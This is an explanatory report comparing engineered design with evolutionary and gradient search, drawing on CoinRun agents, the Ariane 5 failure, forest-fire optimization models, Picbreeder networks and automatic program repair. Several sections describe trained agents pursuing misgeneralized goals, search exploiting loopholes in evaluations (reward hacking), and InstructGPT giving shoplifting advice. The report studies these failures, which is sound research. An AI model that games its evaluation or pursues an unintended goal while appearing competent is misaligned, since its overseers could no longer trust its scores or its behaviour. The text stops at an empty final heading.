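# Engineered Design and Evolutionary Search: How Each Fails Outside the Conditions It Was Made For

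## What do design, search and goal misgeneralization mean?

Engineers can make a working artifact by design or by search. In design, they choose parts whose behaviour they understand and fit them together, as they do with bridges, cars and most software. In search, they set up an automatic process that tries many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. People make neural networks this way today, and biological evolution, which nobody set up, made trees and animals in a similar way. Artifacts of both kinds can fail when circumstances change, though perhaps not in the same way. AI safety researchers have paid particular attention to one such failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays skilful in new circumstances but uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

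### Design and search

This report takes its distinction between design and search from Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020). Flint describes design as a loop of construction and factorization. The maker puts materials together and finds out how they behave (construction), then divides the result into parts, each with a short and accurate account of what it does (factorization). For example, a programmer completes the loop once by writing one long function, getting it running and then splitting it into small documented ones. Search also involves construction, but evaluation replaces factorization. A program generates a candidate, a formula scores it, and nobody needs to know how the candidate works.

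Flint's example is sorting a list of integers. A programmer can write a sorting routine and explain, part by part, why it handles any list. Someone else can train a neural network until it sorts every test list correctly, and still not know what it will do with a list longer than any in the test. (Flint's own concern is what this does to trust.)

*Design* means building an artifact and dividing it into parts whose workings the maker can explain. *Search* means generating many candidate artifacts and keeping those that an automatic evaluation ranks highest. An artifact's *design conditions* are the inputs, environments and hardware that its designers planned for, or that were present when a search selected it. Real projects mix the two methods. People design the scoring formula that a search uses, and Flint remarks that programmers fall back on trial and error when code is badly tangled.

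### How a search runs

An *evolutionary algorithm* is a search that keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) describes a simple version for neural networks that choose actions. Each candidate is a long list of numbers, θ, the weights of one network, and the first population is random.

A generation begins with scoring. The program lets every network act in its environment and records how much reward it collects. This number is the network's fitness, and the rule that produces it is the *fitness function*. The program then sorts the population by fitness, and only the top few become parents. To fill each place in the next generation it picks one of these parents at random, copies it, and adds a little noise to every weight:

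θ′ = θ + σε

Here ε is a list of random draws from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the change. The program copies one network into the next generation unchanged. To choose it, the program runs each of the leading candidates thirty more times, to reduce the effect of lucky scores, and picks the one with the best average.

Many evolutionary algorithms also combine segments of two parents, a step called crossover (*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, 2024). The networks above don't use crossover because there is no easy way to combine what two networks have learned, as *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization* (2019) explains. With or without crossover, candidates survive based only on their scores, regardless of how they achieved them.

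Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, keeps a single candidate. The program computes a loss, a number for how badly the network is doing, and the slope of that loss with respect to every weight. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and computes the slope again. This is still a search in Flint's sense, though it looks quite unlike evolution, because the loss and its slope evaluate the current candidate and the change in weights constructs the next one.

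A proof by Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, makes the kinship exact in one case. They took a single network with weights x and loss U(x), proposed random changes of typical size σ to all its weights, and accepted each proposal with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)). ΔU is the resulting change in the loss, and β sets how strictly the rule rejects changes for the worse. For small mutations the weights then move as

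dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise that averages out over many runs. The result does not cover mutations that rewire the network, or populations whose members exchange material, and many evolutionary algorithms use one or the other. A lesson from evolved artifacts therefore carries over to trained networks most safely where it depends only on selection by score.

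### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trace the worry about goal misgeneralization to public discussions from 2016. They credit work from 2019 with perhaps the first explicit distinction between a system that loses its skill in new surroundings and one that keeps the skill but pursues a different goal. They set out to demonstrate the second outcome in a trained agent, which nobody had yet done.

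They used CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents play levels they weren't trained on. A program generates each level. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a network to collect more reward.

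Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always against the right-hand wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably, but in these levels "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

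The agents seem to have missed the coin because they were not looking for it, rather than because they were bad at finding it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and the agent collected nearly as much reward as before, so it had been hitting coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right and sometimes jumped. Langosco and colleagues also let agents walk through the end wall to test whether the wall was attracting them. The agents kept going right all 114 times they reached it.

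When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the failure became much rarer, because going right no longer earned quite as much reward as getting the coin.

An early version of the paper called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", and Rohin Shah suggested the present name. Shah and colleagues caution that researchers built many of the known examples on purpose, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. Newer research addresses a narrower question, whether agents stay coherent at all outside their training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. A ranking fitted to part of each agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The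 agents' behaviour was therefore far from random, at least in these toy mazes.

### The formal definition

Armstrong and colleagues give a compact definition. Let R be the reward that the makers intend, E the training environments and E′ the new ones. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and write best(R) for a policy that collects as much R as possible. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if there is some other reward R′ such that

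- on E: π ≈ best(R′) ≈ best(R)
- on E′: π ≈ best(R′), but π is not close to best(R).

In CoinRun, R pays for the coin and R′ pays for reaching the right-hand end.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give conditions that make goal misgeneralization possible. Training is ambiguous between R and R′ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training environment. R′ diverges substantially from R if, in some environment, every policy that is optimal for R′ scores very badly on R. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if training is ambiguous between R and a substantially divergent R′, this method may produce an agent that pursues R′ outside training. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this happening. It also relies on a definition that requires optimal play, which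 no real agent quite meets. CoinRun agents, for example, sometimes die or get stuck.

Shah and colleagues give a toy example of this ambiguity that involves no neural network and can be checked by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by searching for weights on cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. One list offered her a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7, a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. She took the non-stop flight. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for night travel, which score the three flights −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 score them 9, 1 and 3, so the non-stop flight still ranks first. The two sets of weights also agree on the top flight in the other training list. If the search settles on the wrong weights, the assistant matches all of Alice's training choices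 but later books her expensive night flights.

### Four failures

With small changes, CoinRun can also illustrate three failures that are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization.

Suppose the programmers had carelessly rewarded the agent for touching the right-hand wall, since the coin was always there. Touching the wall would be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. An agent that ran past a moved coin to the wall would take the same path as before, but it would now earn full reward. This failure would be *specification exploitation* (also called specification gaming or reward hacking), which means scoring well on the written evaluation while failing its purpose. Computing the written reward for the failed run distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on that reward.

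That test requires a record of what the evaluation would have rewarded, and sometimes there is none. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the model had learned to be informative whatever the question, because harmful questions were rare in training. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the ratings were at fault. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

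*Overfitting* means fitting the cases used for selection at the expense of other cases. An agent trained on a few levels might memorize the jumps for each and die on a new level, even with the coin in its usual place. A *held-out test* reveals overfitting without any change in the design conditions. It runs the agent on new levels from the same generator, which are used only for judging the agent.

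In a *capability failure*, the artifact stops working competently towards any goal once conditions change. Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected so many penalties that it would have scored higher by standing still.

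Researchers can distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure by testing whether some goal explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed table of reactions does. Langosco and colleagues compared the two explanations in a small grid world, using the negative logarithm of each path's probability, where a lower score means a better explanation. For paths on which the agent competently reached the wrong place, the goal-based explanation scored 14.1 and the reaction table 30. For paths on which its behaviour had broken down, the scores were 72 and 69, so the table was slightly better. This calculation is intractable in large environments, so researchers instead look for a non-trivial task that the agent is visibly performing well. Shah and colleagues also require that a little retuning would get the agent to perform the intended task. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability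 failure.

| Failure | Written score when it fails | Fresh cases under the design conditions | Behaviour when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification exploitation | High | High score | Competent at what the score rewards |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Passes | Competent at something else |
| Capability failure | Low | Passes | Serves no goal competently |
| Overfitting | Low | Fails | Varies |

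A single system can fail in more than one of these ways. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that makers may specify a goal imperfectly, and that the system may then generalize badly even from that goal.

### Artifacts without goals

Goal misgeneralization can occur only in a system that has a goal, and many products of search have none. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes describing a system either as a device, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by what it optimizes, and using its behaviour to infer which description is more probable. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is much easier to describe as trying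 to win than to describe weight by weight.

Like the stone, an electronic circuit has no goal, and neither does the layout of an untrained neural network. If a search selects a circuit at room temperature and the circuit fails in the cold, the failure is therefore not goal misgeneralization. It does have the same structure as the CoinRun agent's failure. Circuits that worked only at room temperature scored as well during selection as circuits that also worked in the cold, so the search had no basis for favoring the more robust ones.

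Shah and colleagues suggest a broader use of "goal", in which an image classifier that labels any picture containing snow as a wolf can be seen as having the goal of detecting snow. By that standard, almost any artifact that relies on a coincidence in its design conditions would count as a case of goal misgeneralization. The term would then no longer identify what makes the failure dangerous in agents, which is that the skill survives and serves another end. The circuit in the cold stops working. Strictly, then, the term applies only to agents. Failures of circuits and network layouts can show what selection by score leaves undetermined, but they are not evidence about what an agent will pursue.

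## How do engineered systems fail outside their design conditions?

The design of an engineered system includes an explanation of why its parts work. That explanation depends on assumptions about the system's operating conditions, and these can become false even if the system doesn't change. This happened with the first Ariane 5 rocket, and investigators reconstructed the failure almost step by step.

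### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it swerved off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an independent inquiry board appointed by the European and French space agencies, traces the loss to the conversion of a single number in software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

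The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and motion. The unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, so one could take over if the other broke.

One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north, assuming that the rocket was standing still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on earlier Ariane rockets the engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the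 project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed that nobody wanted to change code that worked well on Ariane 4. The alignment program therefore kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

During that time it calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored this quantity as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the number exceeded the limit and the conversion caused an error.

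The specification required a unit to respond to any error by reporting the failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The backup unit, running the same program on the same motion, did this less than a tenth of a second before the active unit. When the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the airflow tore it apart.

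The inertial units behaved as programmed, and the board noted that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The shutdown rule made sense for the random component failures its writers had in mind, because the faulty unit could be switched off and the other, identical unit used instead. A software error, however, affects both units at once.

This was a capability failure, because the rocket could no longer steer towards anything. But as with the CoinRun agent, earlier successes could not reveal the flaw, because on Ariane 4 the conversion would have behaved identically with or without protection against large numbers. Keeping the code because it had flown well was also closer to selection by score than to design.

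Searchers recovered both units from the wreckage, which was scattered over swamp and savanna, and the memory of the unit that failed last held details the rocket had not transmitted. Investigators checked the code against these records, then reproduced the failure in a simulation that used the real trajectory. The board began work on 13 June and established the technical causes "beyond reasonable doubt" by the time it published its report on 19 July.

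The board also found that the engineers had come close to preventing the accident. They had examined every operation that could cause such an error and identified seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four. They believed the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 motion would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations but dropped the idea in 1992.

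### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle (2000) argue that systems optimized to perform well despite known hazards become robust to those hazards but unusually sensitive to others. They call this combination "highly optimized tolerance" and illustrate it with a model forest. They also mention the Ariane 5 crash as an example.

The forest is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and some cells are likelier targets than others. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire destroys that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield Y is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, on average:

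Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of cells planted and ⟨f⟩ is the average share lost to a fire. If the trees are placed at random, planting more raises the yield only up to a certain density. Above that density, most of the trees form one huge connected cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly everything.

A planner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. The best layouts concentrate firebreaks where sparks are common, so the largest unbroken stands of trees are where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 in a 32-by-32 forest.

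A row of 100 cells is enough to show the drawback. Suppose that 90% of sparks land evenly among the first ten cells and the rest land evenly among the other ninety, and that the planner may leave one cell empty. The best choice is cell 10, which separates the nine trees where sparks are common from the ninety where they are rare. The average loss is then 0.81 × 9 + 0.10 × 90, or about 16 trees. The table compares this layout with one that has its gap near the middle.

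| Empty cell | Average loss, sparks mostly in the first ten cells | Average loss, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 10 | 16.3 trees | 81.8 trees |
| Cell 50 | 49.0 trees | 49.0 trees |

The tuned layout loses a third as many trees as the other layout under the expected sparks, but far more once the sparks move. Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness in their grid. When they exposed an optimized forest to evenly spread sparks, larger fires became more frequent than smaller ones. A single stray tree in a firebreak could also let a fire through. Random forests burn equally badly wherever the sparks land. A planner can gain some protection by accepting less than the maximum yield, which is common engineering practice.

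Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system. It shows how optimization can produce fragility, but it cannot be used to estimate how much of the fragility in a real rocket or power grid comes from optimization. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) adds the criticism that complex systems rarely have a single designer who could optimize the whole. Ariane 5 did not have one, since partners at several contractual levels jointly decided which variables to protect.

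### When the forest evolves

The layouts can also emerge without a planner. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, let them evolve from 1,000 random 16-by-16 forests. In every generation, each forest produced two copies, with an occasional random change from tree to gap or gap to tree. Forests whose yield fell below 0.4 died, as did the lowest-scoring forests whenever the population exceeded 1,000.

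Half of the forests, the "tortoises", received a score averaged over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. The other half, the "hares", received a score based on one random spark per generation. Both kinds evolved firebreaks in the corner where most sparks landed, and their layouts resembled those that Carlson and Doyle had optimized deliberately. The tortoises also kept a firebreak near the opposite corner. The hares lost theirs because sparks there were so rare that, for many generations, the extra trees raised their scores.

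The hares crowded out the tortoises for long periods, until a spark landed in the quiet corner and killed every hare except the 50 that the program kept in a protected niche. In runs without the niche, hares that won the early competition eventually died out.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that forests with high yields must be highly structured "no matter whether the 'design' process is deliberate or random". They remark that an engineer might use a procedure much like tortoise evolution, or might build a hare and accept the risk of disaster for better short-term results. In this model, then, the fragility comes from optimizing for a limited set of hazards, and the range of sparks that affected the score mattered more than whether a person or mutation arranged the trees. If an evolved artifact fails under new conditions, that alone is weak evidence against evolutionary search.

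But the model's planner and evolutionary algorithm maximize the same number, and neither requires an explanation of why a layout works. Real engineers can ask what would happen if the sparks moved, even when no score depends on the answer. The model omits this ability, which might distinguish design from evolutionary search.

### Trusting an artifact through its parts

Tests cover only the conditions that somebody tried. Flint argues in *Search versus design* that people have to understand how a complicated artifact works to trust it beyond those conditions. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve a new aircraft based on the maker's description of each subsystem as well as test results.

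Flint makes "understand" more precise by defining a helpful story about an artifact as an account simple enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough that relying on it causes no harm or surprise. An artifact with such a story is an abstraction layer. It is fully comprehensible if its parts are also fully comprehensible and only a limited amount of construction joins them. Because of that limit, someone can check a very large machine level by level without holding much of it in mind at once.

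Designers can produce artifacts that people understand because they develop each artifact and its explanation together. They alternate between construction and factorization, which means reorganizing the artifact so that it can be explained, and they can reject a solution that works but is hard to explain. Search has no factorization step. Flint expects it to produce tangled results, since the great majority of possible programs and networks are tangled and selecting for performance does nothing to avoid them. Even if gradient descent started from a neatly organized network, most steps would probably make the network less organized.

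A simple program can sort a list by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. After k steps, the new list holds the k smallest numbers in order. Each further step preserves this, so when the old list is empty, the new list holds all the numbers in order. This reasoning works for a list of any length, including lengths nobody has tested.

Test results give no such assurance about a trained network. Before trusting the network with lives, Flint would want to follow numbers through it, write down what each piece does and check the resulting algorithm. This means doing the designer's explanatory work after the search has finished.

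Even the sorting program assumes that the computer can store the numbers it receives. The conversion on Ariane 5 failed because a similar assumption did not hold. People who understand an artifact know which conditions it needs, but someone still has to compare those with the conditions it will meet.

### Objections to the argument

Readers who replied to the essay online questioned several of its steps. One thought the sorting example was persuasive because it demanded unrealistic perfection. After several million successful tests, this reader would choose the network over a human sorter, and would in any case prefer a system that could survive one wrong answer. That seems right for ordinary use, but the reader would choose the network only if the inputs stayed the same, so the objection has little bearing on failures outside the design conditions.

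Another reader pointed out that a formal proof can establish that a program works even if nobody understands the program. Understanding a program is therefore not the only way to justify trusting it, and a search could in principle look for programs that come with proofs. But a proof requires an exact statement of what counts as success. That is easy to write for sorting and very hard to write for turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra, which neural networks can do. The same reader doubted that programmers could write a zebra converter by hand. If they can't, design is not an alternative to search for that task.

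A third objection was that search can also produce separable parts, since living things are modular at many scales. Flint's essay partly accepts this, suggesting that the limited information in a genome pushes evolution towards separable parts. But Flint replied that modules are not enough without an explanation of what each one does. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and are still working out what their parts do. Researchers have explained parts of image-recognition networks and even an evolved circuit, but only after these systems already existed.

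Explanations produced this way can be unreliable. Flint discusses a medical network that researchers trained so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would predict its answers. The tree agreed with the network on only about 85–90% of test cases, so it could not explain the network's answers in the rest.

Perhaps the most useful reply was to distinguish artifacts that work because of their story, the explanation of how they work, from those that work because of their evaluation. Most engineering involves both, since people design something, test it and revise it. Flint answered that a failed test usually teaches a programmer about a general kind of mistake, which is more than a lower score provides. Still, programmers who merely adjust their code until the tests pass can overfit those tests. The alignment code on Ariane 5 had also shifted from relying on its story to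 relying on its evaluation. Engineers could explain why it originally ran after lift-off, but by 1996 that reason no longer applied and the code had only its good record to support it.

### How well do engineers understand large systems?

One reader imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who could not have worked out how they functioned. Flint replied that a fair test would include the documentation, and that people now learn everything they need to understand a smartphone in less than 30 years. This supports the claim that people can understand a designed system, but it doesn't show that the people responsible for a particular system understand it.

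The Ariane 5 reviews dealt successfully with thousands of problems but missed a faulty assumption about a variable called horizontal bias. The engineers had not fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off, and the source code gave no direct justification for leaving it unprotected. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board praised the quality of the project's documents, but their volume had helped to hide the assumption from outside reviewers.

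Carlson and Doyle suggest one reason such gaps are easy to overlook. Good design makes complicated systems behave simply, which hides the complexity that keeps them working. People outside the field, even scientists, then tend to underestimate how much depends on that complexity.

Flint gives a smaller example from writing a short script to manage cloud-computing projects. The script received an error code that normally means "forbidden", so Flint spent some time changing how it logged in, but the service also returned that code for projects that did not exist yet. Flint had applied a standard convention without checking the documentation, much as the Ariane engineers had relied on a safety margin without checking the trajectory, though Flint could easily run the script again.

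The argument therefore assumes a level of understanding that large projects do not always achieve. Yet dividing the system into explainable parts was useful on Ariane 5, even though it did not save the rocket. Before the flight, it let engineers identify seven dangerous variables, including the one that caused the failure. Afterwards, it let the board find the false assumption and recommend specific repairs. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the alignment function would switch off after lift-off, that a fault would no longer shut down the processor, and that engineers would test the unit's electronics on real trajectories. When a network fails on a long list, engineers have no comparable set of possible causes to check. We cannot infer from one thoroughly investigated accident how often engineers find the cause.

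### Inside evolved and trained networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) poses a challenge to Flint's prediction that search produces tangles. The paper examines neural networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the networks and sometimes added to them. The visitors judged the pictures but did not organize the networks.

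These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a finished picture shows the network's output for every pixel, and a similar picture can show everything that one of its neurons does.

One of the pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network that produced it in regular layers, without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures looked the same, but the networks produced them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and particular neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no such symmetry until its final layer, and its earlier layers were patchy and disorderly.

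The researchers also varied individual weights. In the evolved network, changing one weight could alter the height of the mouth, and changing another could make the skull wink. In the trained network, changing single weights produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the tidy organization a unified factored representation and the disorderly one a fractured entangled representation. They found the same contrast in two other pictures.

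A network can evidently develop comprehensible structure without anyone deliberately dividing it into parts. The absence of a target may matter more than the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards fixed target pictures, without people choosing which ones to keep. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals, which hints at disorder similar to that produced by gradient descent. In Picbreeder, the skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and later networks built on that symmetry.

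People's tastes may also have helped, since visitors tend to like symmetrical pictures. Because people chose the pictures, Picbreeder is not a search in the strict sense of selection by automatic evaluation. The two methods that selected for a fixed automatic score gave results much closer to Flint's prediction.

Two later experiments separate some of these influences. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret pictures. The network behind one resulting skull was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, though its parts did not correspond neatly to eyes or a mouth. The comparison is only suggestive, because the skulls were different and the networks came from different algorithms.

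In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how wiring affects a network's internal structure. They kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomized its trainable weights and retrained it with gradient descent. Some of the tidy structure returned, including symmetrical features. They also trained dense networks and removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the intended object. Some weights passed this test, but none did in networks shrunk to the same size by three standard methods. The best number of layers varied between pictures. Gradient descent can find partly organized networks, but apparently only when the layout is favourable.

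It remains uncertain whether tidier networks cope better with new conditions. The two skull networks produce the same image, pixel for pixel, so comparing their outputs cannot answer the question, and varying their weights changes the networks rather than the conditions they face. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to generalize poorly where training examples are scarce. They offer some indirect evidence from GPT-3, an early large language model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have learned a single way of adding, or might have seen enough examples to hide the fractures.

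## Why does a search find loopholes that a designer would not use?

If scoring compared only pictures, the two skull networks would score the same, however differently they work inside. Likewise, a search cannot separate a candidate that does its job from one that only scores as if it did. A *loophole* is a solution that scores well only by exploiting the specification.

Searches tend to find loopholes for three reasons. Evaluations leave out requirements that people take for granted, loopholes may be more common than intended solutions, and choosing the highest score also favours candidates whose scores overstate their quality.

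### What the evaluation leaves out

A test for a sorting program might check only whether the numbers come out in order. This is usually enough for a human programmer, who knows that the output should contain the same numbers as the input. But an empty list also passes the test, and an evolutionary algorithm for repairing programs once made a faulty sorting program return one. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) include this case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution on computers, and remark that people write such tests with human programmers in mind.

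Even experts write fitness functions with loopholes. Lehman and colleagues note that these functions often leave out what experts know implicitly, because experts never think to penalize solutions they would find ridiculous. In one project, underground layouts scored highly on a standard geological measure even though nobody with experience of seismic data would accept them.

A designer may receive the same incomplete specification, but also knows what the artifact is for and what normal ones look like. A conventional search has only the score and whatever its makers build into the way it generates candidates, though candidates written by a language model also reflect some human assumptions. Designers do not always fill such gaps, as with the trajectory missing from the Ariane 5 specification.

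### When loopholes are more common

Suppose that an honest solution turns up once in 1,000,000 independent tries and a loophole once in 10,000. Both pass the evaluation, and the search stops at the first success. The chance that this success is a loophole is

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000) = 100/101

or about 99%. The evaluation does not have to prefer the loophole for this to happen. Giving the honest solution a higher score would help only if the search continued until it found one, which would take 1,000,000 tries on average.

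*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 69 real defects in eight large open-source applications, using two automatic repair systems, SPR and Prophet, that generate small changes to a program and test each one. Even with the widest range of changes, the systems could generate a correct repair for only 24 of the defects, and usually just one per defect. For most of the applications, incorrect repairs that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any of the others, these incorrect repairs were only tens of times as common.

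When the repair systems could make a wider range of changes, their search included correct repairs for more defects, but they often found fewer correct repairs. Testing took longer, and more incorrect repairs could pass the tests before a correct one did.

SPR and Prophet still did far better than these proportions suggest, because they did not try repairs in random order. SPR ranks repairs by handwritten rules, and Prophet ranks them by features learned from successful human repairs. These rankings gave both systems some of the outside knowledge that a search normally lacks. In their standard versions, the search space contained a correct repair for 19 defects. The first repair to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these defects with SPR and for 15 with Prophet.

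Common solutions also have an advantage in an evolutionary algorithm, even though its tries are not independent, since each generation consists of altered copies of the last. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated evolving populations of RNA molecules, which fold into shapes that depend on their sequences. Some shapes result from vastly more sequences than others. The time a population took to discover a shape was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutations produced it. A common shape could therefore take over before a much fitter but rarer one appeared.

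Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found a similar effect in biomorphs, the branching figures that a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins draws from nine whole numbers. They let a population of 2,000 mutate for 100,000 generations without selection. One common shape appeared in about seven individuals per generation, while a rare one appeared only twice in the run.

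The common biomorphs also tended to be simple. Martin and colleagues explain this by imagining a monkey at a keyboard. The monkey is very unlikely to type a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if the string is "01" repeated 500 times, a 21-character program can print it, and the monkey is far more likely to type that program than the digits themselves. For the same reason, random variation produces results with short recipes more often.

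This may be why loopholes are so common. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a gap in the score is often "functionally simpler" than doing the intended task. For example, returning an empty list takes less code than sorting one. The repair data are more direct evidence than the RNA shapes and biomorphs, which are not loopholes.

### Light-seeking robots

The more common solution can also be the better one. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, put eight small robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle and let them evolve ways of reaching it. Each robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a tiny network that detected which sensor was receiving more light and set the speed of each wheel. The network's four weights could each take 16 values, giving 65,536 possible controllers.

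The robots ran the evolution themselves, without a central computer. Each robot broadcast its weights one at a time, usually after raising or lowering each by one step. Robots that had recently reached the lamp broadcast more often, and robots that had done badly were more likely to accept weights from others. After reaching the lamp, a robot moved to a random place at the edge of the pen and started again.

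For comparison, the researchers designed a controller based on a textbook rule by Valentino Braitenberg, in which the robot steers towards whichever side is brighter, and tuned its weights by hand as well as they could. This robot curved left and then right as it moved towards the lamp. Many evolved robots instead spiralled towards the lamp, turning continually in one direction and tightening or widening the curve according to the light.

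Over six runs, the evolved robots came to reach the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones, even though their spinning path looks wasteful. A statistical test put the probability that evolution had done better at 0.935, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The textbook rule was hard to use because the robots read their light sensors infrequently. A fast robot would travel too far before it detected that it had turned past the lamp, so the designed version had to run below top speed, while the spinning robots could go faster.

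Watson and colleagues suggested that spinning might have evolved so often because it occupied more of the search space, was less affected by differences between robots, or scored higher. Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, later reported that an analysis had found spinning in an extremely large part of the space and the textbook rule in a tiny part. They also reported that spinning worked at higher speeds and despite hardware differences, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

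These advantages may be connected. A slightly weak motor has much the same effect as a small change in the weights, so if a wide range of weights produces spinning, the robot still spins. The textbook rule needs a delicate balance that the same motor could upset. Still, a solution that tolerates small changes in its weights may not tolerate a new environment.

The robots' score depended on how often they reached the lamp, which was what the researchers wanted, so spinning was a strange way to earn points but not a loophole.

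### How selection favours errors

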